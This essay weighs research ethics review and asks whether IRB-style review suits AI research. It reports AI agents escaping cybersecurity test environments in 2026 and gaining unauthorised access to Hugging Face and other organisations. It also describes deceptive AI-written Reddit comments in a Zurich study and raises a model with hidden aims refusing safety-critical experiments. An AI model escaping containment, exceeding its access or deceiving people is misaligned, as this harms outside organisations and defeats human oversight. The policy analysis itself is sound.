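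Social scientists disagree about whether their primary duty is to avoid harm. When an American Anthropological Association task force proposed this duty for anthropologists in 2010, some members welcomed it and others wanted a duty to do good. Bryan Bruns, who helped communities manage irrigation, replied that his work was meant to reduce what a few large landowners were taking at others' expense, and that he could not see how to do this without harming the landowners. But researchers may judge badly who deserves exposure, and most people who give interviews have far less power than Ford. The argument for allowing harm is strong when the subjects are public officials and large organisations, and weaker when they have less power.

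Research can also hurt people who never took part in it. James Dwyer, a law professor, argues in *The Most Dangerous Branch of Science* that biased or incompetent studies lead to bad policy for welfare recipients, prisoners and others who cannot easily challenge the findings. The commission of the 1970s told boards not to count the effects of research on public policy as a risk. Dwyer thinks it had only valid research in mind, and he wants boards to examine a study's design and to be wary of funders who lobby for a cause. His concern is reasonable, but boards would need the expertise that Schrag says they lack, and they would gain a say over politically contested conclusions.

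Large experiments raise a related problem. Harvey (2016), in *Ethics in the Era of Big Experiments*, describes an experiment in which Stanford and Dartmouth researchers sent election mailers to about 100,000 registered voters in Montana. The whole study covered some 30 percent of the state's registered electorate. Harvey doubted that existing board procedures were adequate for experiments like this one. Schrag's defence of conversation between adults does not cover it either, because the researchers sent voters mail rather than talking with them.

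### What review costs and what it catches

Schrag cites a survey of ethnographers in which only 8 percent thought the changes their committees wanted would protect participants, and 32 percent thought the changes would harm them. The figures are accurate, but they come from a small subset of respondents. The survey, reported in *Ethnographers’ Experiences of Institutional Ethics Oversight* (Wynn 2011), received 315 responses, mostly from five English-speaking countries. Only respondents whose committee had asked for major changes to their latest project answered this question. They made up about a fifth of the total, or some fifty or sixty people, so the 8 percent represents four or five of them.

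The rest of the survey is much more favorable to committees. About three-quarters of respondents said their committee had recommended no significant changes to their latest project. 56 percent agreed that review in general protects participants, and half disagreed that it is an unwarranted intrusion on researchers' autonomy, though only a quarter thought it improved ethnographic research. Wynn recruited through mailing lists and acquaintances, and warns that people with memorable experiences may have been more likely to reply. If so, ethnographers in general may be even less hostile to review than the respondents.

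A survey like this cannot count projects that people gave up or never proposed. Schrag concedes that "we cannot measure the research lost to ethics review", in a passage Ellen Marakowitz quotes in her review for the AAUP, the American professors' association. He still calls it "clear" that society has fewer books and articles as a result. That is plausible, especially for students with a year to finish a thesis, but he criticises McCarthy for the same sort of inference from missing evidence.

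Delay is easier to measure. UC San Diego (2024) collected median review times from eight large universities:

| Type of review | Fastest university | Slowest university | Average of the eight medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | 5 days | 37 days | 16 days |
| Expedited | 16 days | 57 days | 38 days |
| Full board | 38 days | 97 days | 64 days |

The first row matters most because federal law does not require a board to review exempt research. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (2021), which examined the top fifty research institutions, calls such review over-compliance. Some of the delay in other categories may also have little to do with ethics. Kassulke reports in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Efficiency Project showing early success* that the University of Wisconsin–Madison cut its median time to approval from 80 days to 45 by reorganising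 the work of its board office.

The time boards spend on harmless projects may also put people in dangerous ones at greater risk. Jerry Menikoff, then the director of OHRP, said in 2010 that boards using the exemptions have more time for riskier research. The department's lawyers had said much the same in 1979. The argument is sensible, but nobody in the dispute has compared boards that gave up low-risk work with boards that kept it.

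Complaints no longer come mainly from people who do interviews. *Science Is the Thing* (Morris, Jussim and colleagues, 2025) calls for a new balance between review boards and investigators, and its authors include a brain-imaging researcher and a neurobiologist.

Schrag does offer one clear success for ethics review. Gilbert Burnham, a public health professor at Johns Hopkins, told his board that a survey of deaths in Iraq would not record people's names, but the forms his team used had a space for them. Because Burnham had made the promise in a protocol, the university could hold him to it, and it suspended his right to lead research on human subjects. Schrag says he cannot think of a comparable case outside health research. But Burnham's method was a survey, and a political scientist conducting one could have broken the same promise.

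### Other ways to protect people

Most critics of review accept that social research can go wrong, and each of Schrag's alternatives suits a particular kind of failure. An outside reader who checked Scheper-Hughes's manuscript before publication might have caught the passage about brothers and sisters. Training in his own discipline might have taught Venkatesh not to share his notes. The University of Pennsylvania already excuses researchers with such training from spelling out every detail of some projects that may change along the way. A law protecting research notes from subpoena would have answered MIT's worry that prosecutors would use interviews with antibusing activists and let the interviews go ahead.

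Schrag also suggests waiting for complaints, as universities do with plagiarism. This is his weakest proposal. He admits that people may lack the knowledge, time or money to complain, and a complaint comes after the damage. But it would produce some record of what social scientists actually do wrong. Others would keep prior review but give it to people who know the field. Shore's *The bureaucratization of ethical integrity* (2024), for example, proposes a decentralised system.

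The most direct test of lighter review was planned at the University of Chicago. Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor there, worked with the university's review board on a web tool that asks researchers simple questions, such as whether the study involves children or is likely to cause pain or embarrassment. Someone who answered no to everything would receive an exemption within minutes, and any yes would send the project to ordinary review. In *Reforming the IRB in Experimental Fashion* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Ben-Shahar proposed testing whether this was safe by assigning studies at random to the tool or the board. The trial would compare the two on delay, cost and researchers' satisfaction, and also on harm to subjects, complaints, data breaches and misreporting.

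The trial had not begun by December 2019, and no results seem to have appeared since. The University of Chicago's 2025 guidance for the biological sciences still says that under university policy the board "must make the final determination regarding exemption".

Even a completed trial would have had difficulty answering the most important question, whether the tool led to more harm. Ben-Shahar expected hundreds or thousands of protocols a year, which is plenty for measuring delay. But if harm occurred as often as in the behavioural projects of 1976, in about one study in 180, only five or six studies in a group of a thousand would cause harm. Even if the tool doubled that number, the difference between two groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The trial would also include only the safest studies, so the true rate would probably be lower.

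A smaller pilot of a similar tool did produce results, which the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. The tool processed 264 studies, took researchers less than 15 minutes on average and reached the same decision as the university's board in 81 percent of cases. The association suggests that the true figure might be as high as 94 percent, after allowing for universities with stricter rules than the federal ones and for up to 23 cases in which investigators had misunderstood the exemptions. The second allowance is too generous, because such misunderstandings were what federal officials feared when they advised against self-exemption in 1995. Agreement with the board also shows only that the tool is a good substitute for it, not that the board's decisions were right.

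Some universities have adopted self-exemption without waiting for a trial. UC Irvine lets faculty exempt their own studies in certain categories and sends back applications that did not need board review. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) sets up a similar system. Tracy Arwood, a compliance officer at Clemson University quoted in *Wait, what?* (2017), gave the main objection, which is that researchers underestimate risks they have grown comfortable with and their careers depend on the results.

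### The burden of proof

Schrag ends his article by arguing that, because review is coercive and has so often interfered with legitimate research, its defenders should have to prove that it works. They would find that difficult, since the bioethicist Christine Grady acknowledged in 2010 that nobody systematically collected data on research risks or even knew how many people took part in research each year. Such evidence has been slow to appear. *Balancing Risk and Rewards* (Sarsons 2022) is a registered experiment that would show about 900 people hypothetical protocols with randomly varied features. It would examine how boards reach decisions, not whether those decisions protect anyone, and its registry entry lists no results.

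Grady was talking about all research on people, though, including drug trials. If a lack of proof were enough to end review, it would end review of experimental surgery too, and Schrag does not want that. He distinguishes medicine from social science by their records of abuse. Doctors had injected patients with cancer cells and left men with syphilis untreated before the government required boards, and no one has shown comparable abuse in social science. His claim about the burden of proof therefore depends heavily on his first premise, and the evidence for that premise is an old survey, one official's memory and the absence of known scandals.

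That is still more than the defenders have offered for reviewing an ordinary interview with a competent adult, who can refuse to answer or walk out. The defenders should bear the burden of proof for such interviews. It should shift to the researcher when a study deceives people, when they cannot easily refuse, or when, as in Montana, it reaches a large share of an electorate. Universities are best placed to replace these presumptions with evidence, because they hold the protocols and receive the complaints. Those that now allow self-exemption could start by publishing how many complaints came from studies no board had seen.

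## What the precedent says about reviewing AI research

Schrag does not seem to have applied his history to AI, and he had stopped posting on his blog before the question became pressing. Most people who drew the comparison took it from another book, *From Oversight to Overkill*, in which the physician Simon Whitney argues that IRBs hold back medical research. The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the book, and Crawford (2023) used that review to argue more generally against requiring people to get approval before they act.

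Crawford thinks the boards fit a pattern also seen in American drug regulation. In 1906 Congress gave the regulator power to punish fraud but not to approve drugs. After a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, new drugs had to be approved as safe, though approval was automatic if the regulator took longer than 60 days. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 law ended automatic approval and also required proof that a drug worked. Crawford calls this a ratchet, because the rules tighten after each disaster and anyone who loosens them seems not to care about safety. He would rely more on legal liability, which he credits with eventually cutting factory injuries by around 90 percent. He mentions AI only in passing, as another field where liability might work.

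His history of the boards is less reliable. He dates the Johns Hopkins death of 2001 to 1998 and blames OPRR for a shutdown that its successor ordered. He also repeats Whitney's judgment that boards worked well for almost 25 years after 1974, which Pool and his allies would hardly have accepted.

Some people who discussed Whitney's book online wondered whether boards could review AI research too, and one liked the idea because it might slow AI down. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might welcome the two-month wait that social scientists complain about.

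### Stanford's condition on grants

Most AI research never reaches an existing board. The Common Rule covers research about people, so boards usually treat a study of an algorithm as outside their remit. When people do take part, under federal rules boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. A board might check that volunteers in a face-recognition study had consented, but it would not ask whether a government could use the software to track down dissidents.

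Stanford University set up its Ethics and Society Review to ask that kind of question. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Applicants to a large AI funding programme at the university write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and explain how their design will reduce those risks. The programme first picks, on merit, the proposals it wants to fund. At least two academics on the review panel, from different fields, then read each one. The panel can pass it, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. The programme makes the final decision, but it releases no money until the review is complete.

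In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals. It sent back all six of the large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported all 41. The panel asked whether the AI tutors planned by one large project would replace teachers, and the researchers agreed to design the software for use with a teacher in the room. Another team, developing a sensor for stress at work, promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper it published. This was a modest concession because it would not bind an employer who bought a commercial version.

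In a survey of researchers with small grants, 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. But only 23 of the 35 teams replied, and a few researchers had chosen the programme because of the review. The survey also covered only researchers' opinions of the process, so it cannot show whether the review prevented any harm.

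In 1979, officials disagreed about how risky survey research was, whether review was the right remedy and what the law authorised. Stanford's scheme does fairly well on these questions. The risks are serious, although most depend on what other people later do with the research, which neither the applicants nor the panel can know. Review is a reasonable remedy because the panel mostly gives advice, while the design can still change. It also needs no special legal authority, since a funder can attach conditions to its own money.

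But the federal system also began as a condition on grants, and there are already signs that Stanford's scheme could grow. Bernstein and colleagues list sustainability, bioengineering and elections as other subjects for this kind of review. They also found that panellists naturally acted as reviewers, though they were meant to be coaches.

### Oxford's caution and a proposal on carbon

The University of Oxford first asked whether AI research needed a new system of ethics review. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report on a half-day workshop in March 2024, where researchers and ethics committee members agreed that the existing principles and committees were mostly suitable. Some worried that committees would treat every project involving AI as high-risk. They thought a new diagnostic tool might deserve full review, but a project that only used AI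 to turn its findings into art might not.

Oxford is setting up a panel of specialists to advise its committees and a register of AI studies. It is also looking into "rolling review" for projects that change along the way. Rolling review makes sense in a field where the best technique may change between approval and the start of a study, but it would give committees repeated chances to add demands. The workshop did not work out how a committee should judge a project's effects on society or the environment, and Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and other bodies may be better placed to judge them.

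In *Pushing the Limits*, Gold and Purves (2026) want ethics committees to consider the environmental impact of research. They propose four screening questions: whether a project uses specialist hardware such as graphics processors, whether it uses cloud computing "for reasons of scale or convenience", whether its algorithms need more computing power or storage than ordinary desktop software, and whether it relies on services that do any of these things, such as large language models. A yes to any question would send the project to ethics review. An oral historian who used a language model to transcribe a tape would again have to go before a committee, this time because of the electricity the model uses.

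Gold and Purves do not want to review everything that involves a computer. They avoid a numerical threshold because it would treat nearly identical projects differently, but any threshold does that. Without one, their questions cannot distinguish a single chatbot query from training a large model. They do not estimate how much a typical project covered by their questions emits, or how much review would reduce those emissions.

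Review also looks like an awkward remedy. Reviewers would have to judge, among other things, whether a method that used less computing could achieve the same result. That requires knowledge of each field, which social scientists have found that boards lack. A university could more simply measure how much computing its departments use and buy it from cleaner data centres.

The authority for such reviews is uncertain too. Of the 22 research ethics policies that Gold and Purves found at leading British universities, 13 mention the environment, mostly in vague terms. In its guidance, the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, suggests that universities limit ethics review to ethical issues and not use it to impose requirements about research quality. Gold and Purves doubt that anyone can separate ethics from quality. They propose classing environmental effects as an ethical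 issue, which would put them within a committee's remit. The national commission brought interviews under review in much the same way in the 1970s, when it replaced a test of risk with a definition.

### AI systems as the subjects

An informal proposal published online would adapt review boards to protect AI systems during experiments. It aims to avoid mistreating systems that might have interests of their own and to give future systems a reason to trust people's offers. Researchers might let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 percent, and watch for signs of distress. The author would accept a voluntary version. The author also sees a serious problem with consent, because a model with hidden aims could refuse exactly the experiments that matter most for safety.

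Nobody knows whether current models can be harmed in the relevant sense, so it is too early to say how risky such experiments are. The author borrows from the Belmont principles but chooses not to examine the drawbacks and benefits of real IRBs, arguing that critics object to how the boards work, not to the principles. Schrag's history is a reason to examine them anyway, because oral historians had few objections to the principle of respect for persons until boards applied it by telling them to destroy their tapes.

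### Does the EU's research exemption cover an escaped agent?

In the EU, the argument is about tests that have already gone wrong. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments during cybersecurity evaluations and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said one of its Gemini models had got into the systems of three companies. The risk is therefore much better documented than the risk from surveys was in 1979, when the health agencies could not name a project that had hurt anyone.

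Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most advanced models must assess what harm those models could do and take steps to limit it. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market.

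Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent had been put into service because it escaped during development. An anonymous Commission official replied that the Office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase" but could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market. Both remarks appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

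In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports a broader statement from the Commission, that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. The two statements are compatible only if developers have duties during testing that the Office does not intend to enforce. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these escapes.

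Legal writers disagree about how far the EU AI Act reaches. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that it may cover models a company never releases. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones.

The official's position resembles that of the NIH director in 1979, who preferred a "reasonable interpretation" of the law to its literal requirements. The official's position is easier to defend than the director's, because these tests harmed outsiders and the official would leave contained tests alone. Still, an anonymous remark to a reporter is a poor way to set the limits of a law, and an amendment would be better.

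Unlike an IRB, the Commission is not asking to approve tests in advance. The Act relies on risk assessments, incident reports and fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Office can also have a model withdrawn from the market, but that is of little use if the model was never placed there. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, says formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January.

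### How far the comparison holds

The environmental proposal is the clearest case of a definition so broad that it would cover harmless work. Officials reviewing AI research would also have a familiar incentive to be too cautious. Crawford quotes a former drug regulator whose team was ready to recommend approval of a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The regulator's supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused, saying "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. An official who approved a dangerous AI experiment would face the same sort of blame, while hardly anyone would notice a useful experiment that never happened. The Commission's reading of its research exemption also resembles how American officials narrowed theirs, although this time lawyers are contesting it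 in public.

The comparison is weaker on consent. Schrag's argument relies largely on the interviewee being a competent adult who knows about the interview and can end it. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The people who argued with accounts run by University of Zurich researchers, in an experiment that became public in April 2025, had not agreed to take part either.

The Zurich team had posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. It broke the forum's rules by not telling users that the comments came from AI. Some of the accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and some comments drew on guesses about a user's age, sex and politics. A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was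 not binding. After the forum's moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a warning and promised stricter review, and the team decided not to publish.

Critics reasonably concluded that the review had been too weak, but the case does not support reviewing everything. Pattullo would have sent this study to a board in 1979 because it deceived people. A committee did see the problem but lacked the power to stop the study.

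The risks of AI research may also grow, whereas an interview is about as dangerous now as it was in 1966. Models are becoming more capable, and according to Bot Mutiny, the Commission's scientific advisers have warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. An exemption that was sensible when the EU wrote the Act may therefore become too generous.

The spread of American review also depended on federal grants, which AI companies do not need. Universities signed assurances to get the grants, but a company that pays for its own research can ignore grant conditions and would have to be bound by a law, such as the EU's. This creates a different danger, that review will end up applying mainly to the researchers who are easiest to control. The Stanford, Oxford and environmental schemes all apply to academics, while the agents that broke into other organisations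 in 2026 belonged to companies.

Companies can also push back in a way that oral historians could not, and governments worry about falling behind in AI. The EU was due to start applying many of its rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, in August 2026, but it postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). These rules concern products, not research, and the EU has delayed them without giving them up, but the decision shows that AI rules do not only get stricter.

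### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most obvious lesson is to write down what review does not cover. A version of Pattullo's formula could exclude AI research from prior review unless it deceives people, acts on people or systems outside the laboratory without permission, or withholds something that people need. The Zurich experiment would still need review under this rule, but the historian's transcription would not. The rule would also exempt a test in a sealed environment, because such a test is not supposed to affect anyone outside, yet the Hugging Face break-in began with a test like that. The rule would therefore need an exception for models capable of breaking out, and officials could widen that exception over time, much as American officials gradually narrowed the exemption for interviews.

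Researchers could declare their own exemptions, with the institution auditing a sample afterwards. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* describes a form of self-declaration in the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethics issues, and outside experts screened proposals before funding. In one part of the programme, though, most of the proposals in line for funding went to the experts automatically, whatever the applicants had declared. Audits can also become an extra layer on top of prior review. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019) argue in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* that prior review has become a "tick box" exercise for some, but they want to keep it and add later review. An audit also comes too late to stop an agent from breaking into someone's systems.

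Any new scheme should record from the start how much harm it finds and how much time it takes, because the defenders of IRBs still lack such figures after half a century. Oxford's register could provide some of this data. But an institution can count only what people report, and Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May 2026. The value of abandoned research would also remain unknown, as it does for abandoned interview studies.

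Expert reviewers would avoid some of the mistakes that social scientists complain about, and Oxford's specialist panel is a sensible start. But many of the people who best understand advanced models work, or hope to work, for the companies that build them, which is a conflict of interest much like the one on Duke's board in 1999. Expertise also would not settle disputes about values, since computer scientists have no special authority on questions such as whether an AI tutor should replace a teacher.

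Researchers should also be able to appeal, a requirement that HHS considered in 2011 and then dropped. An appeal helps a senior academic more than a student on a deadline, and it would achieve little if the people hearing it feared the same bad publicity as the board. It also corrects only mistaken refusals. The Reddit users in the Zurich study could not have appealed against its approval, because they did not know the study existed.
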